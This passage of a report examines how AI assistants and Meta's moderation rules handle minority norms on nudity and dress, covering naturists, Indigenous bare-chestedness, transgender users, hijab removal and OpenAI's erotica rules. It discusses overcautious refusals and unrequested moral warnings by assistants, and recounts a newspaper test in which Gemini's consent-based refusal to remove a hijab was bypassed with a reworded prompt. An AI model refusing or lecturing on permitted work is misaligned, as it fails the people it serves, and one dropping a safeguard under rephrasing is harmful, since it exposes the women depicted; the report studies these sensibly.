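# Aligning general-purpose AI assistants to minority community norms on nudity and sexuality

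## Communities, their norms and the assistants that meet them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write documents and, in many cases, draw pictures on request. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A few companies train these models and write the basic rules for their behaviour, including rules about nudity and sex. Researchers call making a model behave as people intend "alignment", which leaves open whose intentions should count. The companies' rules apply across countries and cultures, including to groups whose habits most people do not share, such as naturists, who socialise without clothes; kink communities; transgender people; Indigenous peoples who customarily go bare-chested; and religious communities that expect more covering than their neighbours do.

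Much of what these groups do is lawful minority practice, meaning that it is legal where they do it, but most people do not do it and many find it strange or offensive. Each group has community norms, the written or unwritten rules that members expect one another to follow. When a group asks an assistant for help with its own affairs, the assistant has to rely on some set of norms, which may not be the group's.

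Suppose a naturist club owns a lake with a small beach. Its secretary asks a general-purpose assistant for a guide for first-time visitors, a photography policy, and an illustration of the beach for the club's website, showing fictional adults swimming and reading nude.

These are ordinary jobs, and naturist organisations have done the first two many times. The guide has to be frank to be much use to a nervous visitor. The *First Timers Primer* (2021) from the American Association for Nude Recreation (AANR), the largest naturist body in North America, tells newcomers to bring two towels each, one of them to sit on. *Swimming Pool and Naturist Etiquette*, from the Canadian group ONNO, explains what to do about an erection (cover it with a towel or turn over) and adds that they are rare at naturist events. *Rules and etiquette*, from the club Tiger Mt Nudists, lets first-time visitors stay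 dressed but expects them to undress on later visits when the weather permits. The photography policy need not describe a body at all, but the illustration mainly shows bodies.

### Who decides what the secretary gets

The developer is the company that trains the model and sets its basic rules. A deployer builds a product or service on the model, such as a firm that adds a chat assistant to the booking software it sells to campsites. The user is the person talking to the assistant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public rulebook for its models, calls the deployer a "developer". Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), calls it an "operator".

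Askell and colleagues assign roles by what someone does in the conversation, so the same club is a user when its secretary types into the Claude app and a deployer if it puts an assistant on its own website. Both companies generally give their own rules more weight than a deployer's instructions, and a deployer's instructions more weight than a user's, though Anthropic gives users some protections that deployers cannot remove. Neither company includes communities as such in this order. Naturists can influence an answer by acting as deployers or users, by persuading the developer, or by having written some of the text the model learned from.

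That learning starts with pretraining. The developer gathers a large body of text, much of it from the web, and the model predicts each word or piece of a word from the ones before. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. After enough adjustments, the model can write fluently on most subjects and has also learned which ideas tend to appear together. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that many of the people whose writing is in these collections do not know it is there, and that developers' values affect the data through the quality filters used to choose what to keep. Outsiders also write about naturism, so a model trained on club etiquette pages alongside jokes, news stories and pornography with "nudist" in the title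 will have learned from all of them.

A pretrained model continues text, so developers use preference training to make it behave like an assistant. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same request and paid annotators rank them. A second model learns to score answers by predicting these rankings, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that score well. Ziems and colleagues observe that the annotators' judgements become the "human preferences" that guide the model, while a project manager or client often decides which values take priority. Few annotators are likely to be naturists. If most of them prefer the visitor guide with a cautionary paragraph at the top, the score will favour cautionary paragraphs, although nobody wrote a rule against naturism.

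Filters are separate classifiers that check what goes into or comes out of the finished model and can block either. A filter for sexual content typically estimates the likelihood that a request or picture belongs to a forbidden category, and blocks anything above a chosen threshold. The written rules for a model therefore do not settle what a product will do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the same distinction, explaining that the rulebook describes the model, while the product also includes monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers. The secretary might therefore receive her guide and her policy but lose the illustration to a filter, even if the model itself would have accepted the request. She probably could not tell which part of the system had blocked it.

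### What naturists expect of one another

In 1974 the International Naturist Federation defined naturism as "a way of life in harmony with nature" that includes communal nudity and aims to encourage self-respect and respect for others and the environment. The definition does not mention sex. Deschênes (2016), in *The Official INF-FNI Definition of Naturism*, checked the federation's guidebooks and found that the English and French texts had changed in the 1998–99 and 2004–05 editions. He found no sign that a congress had approved either change, and he suspected that someone had retranslated the German version. The federation lost track of its own definition for years, so the web copies used to train a model presumably include several versions.

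Naturist organisations agree on the main point, though, which is that social nudity is not inherently sexual. AANR tells first-timers that a nude environment has no "special sexual connotation". The Naturist Society (2018), another American organisation, says "Nude is not lewd" and forbids overt sexual activity in the same rule. British Naturism's *Family Values and Safety in Naturism* explains that eroticism depends on tease and taboo and fades once everyone has undressed. An outsider may doubt this, since British Naturism is an interested party describing its own members' experience. But the assistant need not believe a theory of eroticism to help the club's secretary, who needs a guide that tells visitors how members expect them to behave.

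A community's norm can also be the opposite of the majority's. Cypress Cove, a resort in Florida, requires nudity in the pool and prohibits lingerie and suggestive attire, according to a Grinnell College page on nudist subculture. Most people, and any filter that works by measuring bare skin, would rank a woman in lingerie as more decently dressed than a naked one, although the woman in lingerie is the one breaking the resort's rules.

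Naturists are stricter about photography than almost anyone else. AANR (2025) tells visitors never to take a picture without clear prior consent and to keep anyone who hasn't consented out of the background. Most resorts prohibit photography or limit it to certain areas, and those that allow phones may hand out stickers to cover the cameras. The Naturist Society lets guests at its gatherings photograph family and friends only at their own camp or room sites, with permission from everyone in the frame. British Naturism bans personal photography at its events. Its official photographers need permission to include someone, and the organisation needs express permission from any recognisable person before it publishes a picture. Under its *Event Terms*, guests can wear wristbands that determine how they appear in pictures. Tiger Mt Nudists requires a board member's approval for photography. A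 good photography policy for the lake club would choose among these arrangements, all of which are stricter than the usual rules at a hotel or public beach.

Norms differ between naturist groups. SCNA, a group in southern California, distinguishes itself from others by its openness to affection, from holding hands to massage, where the venue permits it, though it too rules out open sexual activity. An assistant that knew AANR's etiquette could still write the wrong guide for SCNA, so it has reason to ask a club about its norms before assuming that all naturists share them.

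The number of people concerned depends on who counts as a naturist. An Ipsos poll commissioned by British Naturism found that 14% of people in the UK, or 6.75 million adults, describe themselves as naturists or nudists, up from 6% in a similar poll in 2011. AANR has about 30,000 members but says that it serves 52 million "clothing-optional enthusiasts", a category that must include many people who have never joined a club. The large figures suggest that the practice is less exotic than it looks, but the people who maintain and enforce its norms are a much smaller group. According to a British Naturism guide, nudity in the UK is not a crime unless there is a sexual context or an intent to cause alarm and distress.

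Naturists have begun to say what they want from AI, starting with protection. In a statement of May 7, 2026, AANR (2026) condemned "nudify" tools, which generate explicit images of people without their consent, and complained that such tools advertise on Facebook and Instagram and that some are available in Apple's and Google's app stores. It also condemned AI-generated emails that make incendiary allegations about people taking part in lawful naturist activities. AANR based its argument on privacy, citing its clubs' limits on photography and their rule that nudity is not erotic, and did not ask developers to let assistants draw nudes.

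A reader's comment below the statement came closer to making that request. Don Ramsey, of the nudist resort Natures Hideaway, wrote that the mainstream systems he had used, including ChatGPT and Copilot, would not generate or edit images that include nudity. He accepted that the restriction exists to prevent abuse, but wanted nudists to teach developers the difference between non-sexual nudism and sexualised material. This is the view of one member of the public, and nothing indicates that AANR shares it. A developer looking for the naturist position on AI would find that AANR is worried about consent and Ramsey about misunderstanding, and these concerns are compatible.

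### Communities that want something else

Kink communities, whose members practise consensual bondage, dominance and the like, often cannot argue, as naturists do, that their practices are not sexual. They need an assistant to distinguish lawful sexual practices from abuse. For transgender people, and for Indigenous peoples who customarily go bare-chested, much of the trouble comes from rules that count some people's bare chests as nudity but not others'.

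Other groups find the usual default, meaning what an assistant does without other instructions, too loose. On October 1, 2026, the Guardian reported that its reporter had asked four assistants to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) recounts that the newspaper ran the test after a far-right French member of parliament posted a photograph of a real Muslim woman, altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. ChatGPT and Grok complied. Gemini first declined, saying it could not alter someone's appearance without their consent, but produced the woman without her hijab when the reporter asked for a more "western" look. Claude, which does not generate or edit images, said it would not make such an edit.

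SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes how ChatGPT and Grok distinguished between removing a hijab and removing a dress. Both declined to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT explained that taking off a hijab changes a head covering, while taking off a dress exposes the body. Grok called removing the hijab "a relatively straightforward clothing/hair change". ChatGPT acknowledged only later in the exchange that showing the hair of someone who wears hijab can violate her privacy or religious practice.

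This test used only a handful of prompts about a fictional woman, so it can't show how often assistants behave this way, but the reasons the systems gave are still informative. Both judged exposure by which skin shows, and drew the line about where a secular Western majority would. That line leaves too much unprotected for a woman who wears hijab, and it treats a naturist's ordinary nudity as sexual. A rule based on the consent of the person in the picture would have suited both people better, and Gemini cited consent as its reason before a reworded prompt got around it.

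### Four ways to override a norm

Overriding a community's norm means replacing it with another in a matter the community could properly settle for itself. An assistant can do this to the lake club in at least four ways, which call for different remedies.

The easiest failure to notice is refusal. A community's secretary asks for a visitor guide, and the assistant declines because the subject is nudity. If the request is lawful and the developer's policy allows it, this is over-refusal, a failure by the developer's own standard. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'" and count excessive caution as a risk as real as harm.

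An assistant may instead class the practice as pornography. It might send the secretary to an adult-content service, or write the guide in a suggestive tone, which would be worse for the club than no guide. Filters can make the same mistake with pictures. *Censorship, AI and the War on Context*, an essay on a designer's website, reports that the image generator Midjourney refused to describe the plaque on NASA's Pioneer 10 spacecraft, launched in 1972, which includes a line drawing of a nude man and woman. The drawing is clearly not erotic, but one anecdote cannot show how common such refusals are.

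A subtler problem is that the assistant writes the guide but adds a warning or moral comment, such as a paragraph on the psychological risks of public nudity or a suggestion that the club reflect on how others may feel. OpenAI treats a close parallel as a violation of its rules. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. The same presumably applies when a swimming club asks for towel rules. A warning that visitors would want for their own purposes, such as one about sunburn, is not a problem, and AANR's own tips include one.

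An assistant can also answer from the majority's viewpoint without refusing or lecturing. The guide allows swimsuits everywhere, although the club, like Tiger Mt Nudists, requires nudity in the pool. The photography policy permits snapshots unless somebody objects, which is normal at a hotel but a serious breach at a naturist beach. ChatGPT's first account of the hijab as a head covering is another example. Such answers are the hardest to catch because they look helpful, and a new secretary might publish them as they are.

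An assistant that declines to help is not always overriding a community's norms. Sometimes the refusal upholds them. If a member uploads a snapshot from the beach and asks the assistant to edit out another guest's towel, AANR would want it to refuse. Other refusals come from limits that apply to every topic. Askell and colleagues let deployers restrict Claude to their own line of business, so an airline's booking assistant might refuse to write a guide for a naturist club just as it would for a chess club. Similarly, Claude cannot draw a naturist beach because it does not generate images. Some matters, above all those involving children or people who have not consented, are also not for a community to settle alone.

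The illustration is the difficult request. The adults in it are invented, the club wants it for its own website, and it isn't sexual by naturist standards. A developer may still decline to generate any nude images, because a tool that draws invented people naked may, with small changes, do the same to real people. This reason doesn't depend on the developer's view of naturism, so refusing on that ground implies no judgment about how the club's members ought to live. But the club still doesn't get its picture, and if the refusal message describes the request as sexual content, the assistant has overridden the club's norm after all.

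## Platform rules on nudity and the communities they removed

Even if the lake club found an image generator that would draw its beach, the secretary would probably want to post the picture on Facebook, where other rules apply. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes AI-generated nudes as well as nude photographs. Social media companies had to apply one nudity rule to many communities years before AI developers did, and their record shows what tends to go wrong.

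Meta's record is the easiest to study because of its Oversight Board, a panel of outside members that Meta created to hear appeals. The Board publishes long, reasoned decisions that often include previously undisclosed facts about Meta's internal guidance. Meta must follow the Board's decisions on individual posts, but it only has to respond to the Board's policy recommendations.

### What Meta forbids

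As of November 24, 2026, Meta's published rule, *Adult nudity and sexual activity*, bans photographs and digital images of adults that show genitals, anuses, close-ups of buttocks or "visible female nipples", but does not list men's nipples. In 2015, because Instagram permitted male nipples, the artist Micol Hebron made stickers of them for women to paste over their own in photographs (The Irish Times, 2023).

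For women's nipples, the outcome depends on the context of the image.

| Context | What Meta does |
|---|---|
| Breastfeeding or an act of protest | Allows the image |
| Medical or health context, such as a mastectomy tattoo | Adds a warning label |
| Gender confirmation surgery | Adds a label and limits viewing to adults |
| Famine, genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity | Adds a label and limits viewing to adults |
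| "Real-world art", such as a painting, with nudity as its focus | Adds a label and limits viewing to adults |
| Most other contexts, including Indigenous custom and naturism | Removes the image |

Meta's rules can treat the same scene differently depending on how the image was made. If a club member painted the beach in watercolours and the secretary posted a photograph of the painting, Meta would show it to adults with a label. Meta would remove an AI-generated image of the same scene as digital imagery. The rule for kink communities is slightly more flexible, since Meta bans images of bondage and domination only when "sexual indicators" are also present.

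The rule on genitals has fewer exceptions, and none for religion. Early in 2023, Meta referred a case to the Board that it considered difficult (Meta, 2023). A state legislator in Maharashtra, India, had posted photographs of an event, one of which showed a nude Jain saint. Monks of one branch of Jainism give up clothing along with their other possessions, so a photograph of one at a public event is far from pornographic. Meta still removed the photograph under its nudity rule.

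### How a post reaches someone who can allow it

Enforcement usually starts with a classifier that estimates whether an image breaks the rule. The classifier can remove a post by itself or send it to a human reviewer. Users can also report posts. The reviewers who handle large volumes of posts, whom Meta calls "at-scale" reviewers, use internal guidance much more detailed than the public rule. A user whose post is removed can appeal, and someone with the same powers as the first reviewer normally reviews it again.

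Meta's at-scale reviewers can apply the exceptions in the table, but only its policy teams can grant an allowance, which is a case-by-case permission for content that breaks the written rule, and only after someone has escalated the post to them. The Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) found that Meta neither instructs nor empowers at-scale reviewers to identify and escalate posts that might deserve an allowance.

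Meta has two allowances that matter for nudity. Its staff decide whether to grant a newsworthiness allowance by weighing the public interest in seeing a post against the risk of harm. A "narrow" newsworthiness allowance covers a single post, and a "scaled" one can cover a whole phrase or type of content. Meta grants a "spirit of the policy" allowance when it thinks the reasons behind a rule and the company's values call for a different result from a strict reading.

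Meta also has confidential guidelines on when to use the second kind for Indigenous nudity. Staff consider whether the nudity belongs to the customs and beliefs of a group in which it is socially acceptable, with regional teams supplying local knowledge, and whether publication could endanger the people in the picture. So Meta had already accepted that some images of bare-chested Indigenous women should stay up, but a Himba woman could not have learned this from the public rule.

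Some accounts can reach the policy teams more easily. Meta's cross-check programme gives listed accounts extra review before a removal becomes final, to prevent mistakes. The Board has asked Meta to publish the criteria for joining the list and to separate accounts that need protection on human rights grounds from those included for business reasons. In March 2026 Meta was still refining the criteria.

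### Four posts of bare-chested women

The Board's decision of June 3, 2025 covers four posts. All four broke the written rule and none qualified for a public exception, so each outcome depended on whether the post reached the policy teams and how they judged it.

In July 2024 an Instagram user, apparently a tourist, posted a photograph of two women in the traditional attire of the Himba people of Namibia. A classifier removed it, and a human reviewer upheld the removal on appeal. Another user posted a short video of a Himba man dancing, with bare-chested women in the background. A classifier sent the video for review, but the review was not a priority, so the video stayed up until its audience grew and the classifier flagged it again. A reviewer then removed it, and the user's appeal failed. At the time, nobody escalated either post to Meta's internal experts.

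In March 2023, a Brazilian political party published a post that showed bare-chested Yanomami women and praised the government's efforts against illegal mining on their land. The party's account was in Meta's cross-check program, but a reviewer removed the post. Someone at the party then contacted a person they knew at Meta, and the policy team granted a newsworthiness allowance and restored the post with a label.

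In May 2023 a German newspaper posted on Facebook about child-rearing in a Mayan village, with a photograph of a bare-chested woman holding a child. Two reviewers found that the post broke Meta's nudity rule. Because the newspaper was in Meta's cross-check program, the post was reviewed again, and Meta kept it up under the spirit of the policy. But the woman was not Mayan. She appears to belong to the Karo people of Ethiopia, and Mayan peoples have no tradition of nudity with cultural or spiritual meaning.

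The Oversight Board ordered Meta to restore both Himba posts and remove the newspaper's post, and agreed that the Yanomami post should stay up. It disagreed with Meta about three of the four posts, including the one that had received the most careful attention.

Meta and the Board disagreed mainly about consent. Meta had refused an allowance for the Himba posts because it saw no sign that the women had agreed to have their images shared and thought these pictures were more likely to be sexualised. It inferred consent in the newspaper's case because a news outlet had published the photograph. The Board rejected that inference and looked at the images instead. The two Himba women stood close to the camera and looked straight into it, and other pictures in the same post showed them with the person who had posted it. The dancers were performing in public, at close range, so they probably knew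 someone was filming.

The Board considered these signs together with Himba custom. Experts told the Board that the Himba do not regard women's bare chests as inappropriate or inherently sexual, and the Board noted that the Himba have been open to visitors sharing their way of life. The Board said that once reviewers establish that a picture reflects such a custom, Meta should treat this as implicit consent, particularly when members of the group post the picture themselves.

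The decision is weakest on individual consent. A community may accept that women go bare-chested at home, but a particular woman may still not want strangers to see her on Instagram. The Board acknowledged that agreeing to a photograph does not always mean agreeing to its distribution, yet its decision cites experts and three public comments but no statement from any of the women in the pictures. Naturist clubs apply this distinction much more firmly and do not treat swimming nude in front of other people as consent to be photographed.

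A minority of the Board gave custom even more weight. They presumed the woman had consented, because the Karo accept nudity and have often let people photograph them. They regarded the mix-up between the two peoples as a third party's minor, good-faith mistake and thought it did not reduce the public interest in the article. The majority replied that the newspaper had probably known the woman was not Mayan and had chosen an unrelated nude picture anyway. In the majority's view, using her to illustrate another people's customs misrepresented her own, and this harmed her privacy and dignity even if she had agreed to the photograph.

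The Board recommended that Meta publish its exception for bare-chested Indigenous women. The exception would cover nudity that reflects socially accepted custom and belief without misrepresenting them, and policy teams would apply it only to posts escalated to them. To get more posts to those teams, the Board suggested that at-scale reviewers look for hashtags, location tags, body paint, jewellery or ceremonial objects. These cues would help, but they might favour women who look the way outsiders expect. The Board also proposed appeal routes through which Indigenous peoples could ask Meta to restore wrongly removed posts, or to remove posts that lacked consent or misrepresented them.

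Meta complied with the rulings on the four posts but has not adopted the recommendation. According to Meta's *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025), the company responded on August 1, 2025, that it was "assessing feasibility" and would explore adding detail to the public rule. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a table updated on June 5, 2026, lists the same status. The public rule still lacked the recommended exception in late November 2026, almost eighteen months after the decision.

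### A couple raising money for surgery

The Oversight Board had already criticised the nudity rule in *Gender identity and nudity* (2023). The case concerned an American couple, both transgender and non-binary, who posted two bare-chested photographs on Instagram. In one, both had tape over their nipples. In the other, only one partner was bare-chested and covered their nipples with their hands. The captions discussed transgender healthcare and asked for donations towards one partner's top surgery, an operation to create a flatter chest.

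Meta removed both photographs for sexual solicitation, although neither broke its nudity rule, apparently because they combined breasts with a link to a fundraiser. Under Meta's internal guidance, such a link could be an "offer or ask", and covering bare breasts with hands or objects was a sexually suggestive pose. Covering the breasts with tape, which kept the photograph within the nudity rule, therefore helped bring it under the solicitation rule. After the Board took the case, Meta called both removals errors and restored the posts.

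Reviewers had cleared the posts several times before removing them. Moderators found nothing wrong with the 2021 photograph after three users reported it, but another reviewer took it down after a fourth report. Reviewers cleared the 2022 photograph twice before a third automated flag led to its removal.

Repeated reviews make it more likely that a permitted post will be wrongly removed. Suppose each review has an independent 5% chance of wrongly removing a permitted post, and only cleared posts can be reviewed again. The chance of wrongful removal is 5% after one review and 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, after four. People whose photographs attract more complaints will therefore lose more permitted posts, even if reviewers treat everyone alike. The Board warned that marginalised users face a higher risk of repeated or malicious reports.

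The decision also showed how hard the nudity rule was to apply. Reviewers had to judge a person's sex and gender identity from a picture and its caption, and to treat the body as female when in doubt. Meta allowed nipples in an explicitly non-binary context but prohibited the same image from a woman who was not transgender. One of the instructions about scars in the surgery guidance was that the scar itself did not have to be visible.

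The Board recommended "clear, objective, rights-respecting criteria" that do not discriminate by sex or gender, to be set after an assessment of their effects on human rights. Its members disagreed about what this required. Some wanted a rule that made no distinction between the sexes. Others agreed in principle but doubted that Meta could control non-consensual images without the distinction, and a third group thought that human rights law permits distinctions with reasonable and objective grounds. Many news outlets nevertheless announced that Meta would "free the nipple", a claim that The Art Newspaper (2023) corrected.

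Meta said in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo* that it would implement the recommendation "in part" by carrying out an internal review. The 2026 rule still refers to female nipples, and Meta did not list the recommendation among its open policy items in March 2026.

### The human rights test and Meta's reasons

In both decisions the Board applied a three-part test from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that sets out when states may restrict expression. A restriction must pass all three parts. The treaty does not bind companies, but Meta promised in 2021 to respect human rights under the United Nations' voluntary principles for business, and the Board uses the test to interpret that promise.

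Legality requires that people be able to find and understand the rule. In 2025 the Oversight Board thought the ban on visible female nipples was clear enough for the four posts. It objected to the allowances because users could not read the guidelines or predict the result.

A restriction also needs a legitimate aim, such as protecting other people's rights, and Meta has a strong argument that its ban on nudity has one. Someone looking at a nude photograph usually cannot tell whether the person in it agreed to its publication, and sometimes cannot tell whether that person is an adult. A ban protects victims without requiring a reviewer to determine either. The 2023 decision cites surveys in which women made up 90% of the victims of non-consensual sharing of intimate images. AI has made the problem worse. In a separate case, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove a post the company had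 left up, and asked it to treat AI-generated sexualised impersonation as a sign of missing consent.

Meta's other aim, protecting users who are sensitive to nudity, is more doubtful. A company may reasonably care that many people do not want to come across naked strangers online, but sensitivities differ. Meta told the Board in 2023 that its policy was not ultimately based on public morals, because moral standards on nudity vary widely between cultures. The public rule nonetheless begins with users' sensitivity, "particularly due to cultural background or age". The Board gave more weight to privacy, noting that governments have used public morals as an excuse to restrict minorities.

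The last part of the test is necessity and proportionality. The restriction must serve its aim, be the least intrusive way to do so, and not do more harm than the aim justifies. In 2025 the Board found that a total ban on images of bare-chested Indigenous women, with only occasional allowances, restricted expression too much, and that a public exception would respect expression better while still protecting the women's privacy. In its 2023 decision, the Board had criticized the nudity rule more broadly because Meta removed posts when labels, age limits or controls that let users avoid nudity could have achieved its aims. Meta already uses labels and age limits for surgery and art.

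These measures would protect viewers who object to nudity, but they would do much less for a woman who never agreed to the picture. With an age limit, every adult on the platform could still see it. Meta argued that its past work had repeatedly shown that allowing all nudity at scale poses severe risks to privacy and dignity, possibly most of all for women and non-binary people. Its reply gives no figures from that work, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the risk. The argument is also stronger against permitting all nudity than against a limited exception for the Himba.

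### Tumblr's ban

In December 2018 the blogging site Tumblr, which hosted many queer and kink communities, banned most adult content, including photographs of genitals and "female-presenting nipples". Apple had removed Tumblr's app from its store a few weeks earlier after child sexual abuse material got past the site's filters. Tumblr allowed exceptions for subjects such as breastfeeding, health and art, but it relied heavily on automated classifiers, which flagged many harmless posts.

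The New York City Commission on Human Rights investigated whether Tumblr's ban had discriminated against LGBTQ users. In a settlement announced in February 2022, Tumblr agreed to revise its appeals process, train its moderators on diversity, review old cases and hire an expert to look for bias in its classifiers. The settlement did not require it to lift the ban. Later that year, under a new owner, Tumblr allowed nudity again if it was labeled, but not explicit sex.

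In September 2025, Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled that Meta had violated a porn actress's freedom of expression by closing her Instagram account, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried on NDTV's *Meta Adult Nudity Policy* page.

### Who loses posts, and how often

The best evidence that removals affect some groups more than others comes from a survey study by Haimson and colleagues, which the Oversight Board cited in 2023. Transgender respondents reported more removals of posts and accounts than others did, and said platforms had often classed their posts as adult content even though the posts followed the rules. Political conservatives and Black users also reported more removals, for different kinds of content. The study relies on what people remembered and how they interpreted the rules, so it is stronger evidence that the groups differ than of how much they differ.

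Witt, Suzor and Huggins examined images of women's bodies on Instagram and found that up to 22% of the removed images did not seem to break any rule. This figure is high, but the study had no comparable figure for men, so it does not show that women fare worse. The Board disclosed that one of its members had co-written one of the studies it cited.

Meta's own figures are less helpful on this question. In the second quarter of 2022, it restored 21% of the Instagram nudity removals that users appealed, but people presumably appeal more often when they think they are right. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026 puts the precision of its enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which implies that about 8% to 9% of actions were mistakes. These averages cover all policies and do not distinguish between groups of users. The report also credits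 large language models with reducing the share of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, but it does not give the number of permitted posts the models removed.

Naturists hardly appear in this evidence. Neither study examined them as a group, and although individual naturists have complained for years about losing posts and accounts, complaints cannot establish a rate. Better error statistics would not fill the gap, because error rates measure how accurately a company applies its own rule and miss every case in which the rule itself overrides a community's norm. If the lake club posts a photograph of consenting adult members swimming nude and Meta removes it, the removal counts as correct. The same is true of the Himba photograph under the public rule.

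The flat ban is at least clear to the club's secretary, who can read it in a few minutes and then crop the photograph or publish it elsewhere. But it cannot distinguish a Himba dance from pornography. Meta's allowances make that distinction possible, but before the Board stepped in they had helped only a political party with a contact at the company and a newspaper on the cross-check list. The people who posted the Himba images had no such contact and were not on the list.

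A published exception would give everyone something to cite in an appeal, but it would not guarantee a correct decision. Meta removed posts from India and Brazil that its published exceptions covered, and restored them only after the Oversight Board selected the cases. Exceptions also add to reviewers' work, and the Board itself complained in 2023 that reviewers had too many to apply. Two years later it recommended another exception, but tried to limit the burden by leaving the final judgement to the policy teams, which most users still cannot contact directly.

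## What AI developers' written rules allow

Meta's nudity rules cover pictures that already exist, while AI developers decide what their models will produce. Developers usually set out these decisions in two kinds of document. One, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, describes how the model should behave. The other, the usage policy, is part of the contract with customers and limits what they may do with the model. A request has to be acceptable under both, and the two can differ considerably on sex and nudity, even within one company.

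The lake club's secretary needs to know what these documents permit and who could change a rule that blocks her. OpenAI has published the most detailed explanation of who can change its rules.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, whether it comes from the Model Spec, a deployer or a user. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. The Model Spec of October 27, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) has five levels, the third of which covers deployers, whom OpenAI calls "developers".

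| Level | Example | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Root | No hateful content about protected groups | Nobody, in any conversation |
| System | No erotica | OpenAI, for instance in one product or for one age group |
| Developer | A campsite firm's instruction to discuss only its own sites | OpenAI or the deployer |
| User | No gratuitous abuse | A deployer or user who says so, such as someone asking for a roast |
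| Guideline | No swearing | A deployer or user, even by implication, such as someone asking for a realistic pirate |

No deployer, community or user can switch off the root and system rules, which together make up the floor. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level to avoid being paternalistic.

To apply the order, the model collects every instruction that might be relevant. It drops any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-ranked one, and then any that a later message at the same level has replaced. Suppose a firm that sells booking software to campsites tells its assistant to keep every answer suitable for children. If the secretary uses that assistant to write her visitor guide and asks for the usual advice about erections, the firm's instruction outranks hers, so the model should leave the advice out. In ChatGPT, no other firm's instructions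 apply, so she should get the full guide.

The same arrangement helps communities that want more restraint. A religious school can tell its assistant not to describe or depict women with uncovered hair, and its pupils cannot override the instruction. OpenAI gives deployers broad freedom to be strict, reasoning that those who restrict users too much will lose customers to competitors, but competition does little for a group too small for companies to compete over.

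Quoted text, attached files and search results have no authority of their own. If the model finds AANR's etiquette online, it can use the page as information but doesn't have to follow it. The secretary can change this by telling the model to apply the rules in a file she attaches. OpenAI has since softened the principle slightly. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the October 2025 version lets models treat some search results and other tool outputs as having implicit authority if that fits what the user wants.

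Location matters less. OpenAI has promised that customisation and localisation in ChatGPT and its other consumer products will not override any rule above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. The same rule on erotica should therefore apply to a Himba user as to a user in Ohio, unless local law requires otherwise.

### The rule on erotica

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec bans erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activities, and extreme gore. It makes exceptions for scientific, historical, news, artistic and other contexts where such content is appropriate. The ban covers text, audio and images.

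This rule is looser than the one OpenAI had before February 2025, when it relaxed its restrictions on sexual and violent content. OpenAI described the change as a move away from "AI paternalism". Fortune (2025) reported that the new guidelines permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* listed the restriction among the platform rules, which were then the highest level.

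In the April version, OpenAI (2025) gave rules at the platform level, then the highest, the same authority as its own system messages. In September it renamed that level "root" and placed it above "system". By October the ban on erotica was at the system level. Deployers and users still could not lift the ban, but OpenAI could now relax it for a single product, or for adults only, without rewriting the rule for everyone. In a note beside the rule, OpenAI says that many users and deployers had asked for a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring how to provide one. It later shelved its planned adult mode for ChatGPT.

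OpenAI's newest Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company has reorganised the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. The release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mentions changes to "some behavioral defaults" but nothing about erotica. OpenAI classes its ban on erotica as a hard rule, not a default, so the note gives no reason to think that the ban has changed. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice.

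OpenAI's new default on following relevant social norms could matter more to naturists than the ban does. OpenAI added it along with guidance on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). For a guide to a naturist beach, the relevant norms are presumably the club's. A model that applied the wider public's norms would recommend swimsuits. The secretary can reduce this risk by describing the club in her request.

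OpenAI's Model Spec illustrates its ban on erotica with two requests. In one, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The model should say that it can't write sexually explicit content and then write a story that is suggestive but not graphic. In the other, a user asks what happens when a penis enters a vagina. The model should answer, because the ban doesn't cover frank information about sex, and a refusal would violate the Spec.

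It is harder to tell whether the rule allows explicit fiction. A short story is presumably artistic, yet the train story gets no exception, so being fiction is evidently not enough, and OpenAI does not explain what would be. A novelist with one explicit scene in a serious book could argue for an exception but cannot predict the result. Kink writers have an additional problem because some consensual scenes imitate force. A story about such a scene may or may not count as depicting "non-consensual sexual activities", depending on whether the model judges it by the characters' agreement or by the acts that follow.

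OpenAI has no looser standard for roleplay between an adult and the model, so its ban on erotica applies there too. In December 2025, OpenAI added stricter principles for users aged 13 to 17, instructing the model to refuse sexualised immersive roleplay with them.

Under a root-level OpenAI rule, the model should also comply with limited requests to translate, summarise, classify, format or correct text the user supplies, even if it would not be allowed to write that text itself. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the material gains little dangerous ability from a translation. A kink group could therefore have its own explicit handbook translated or proofread, provided the model adds no new erotica. Mowshowitz noted that the exception does not extend to sexual content involving minors.

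OpenAI bans erotica in a rule that does not define the term or mention nudity. OpenAI does not explain whether depicting a naked person who is doing nothing sexual counts as erotica.

### What OpenAI's customers agree to

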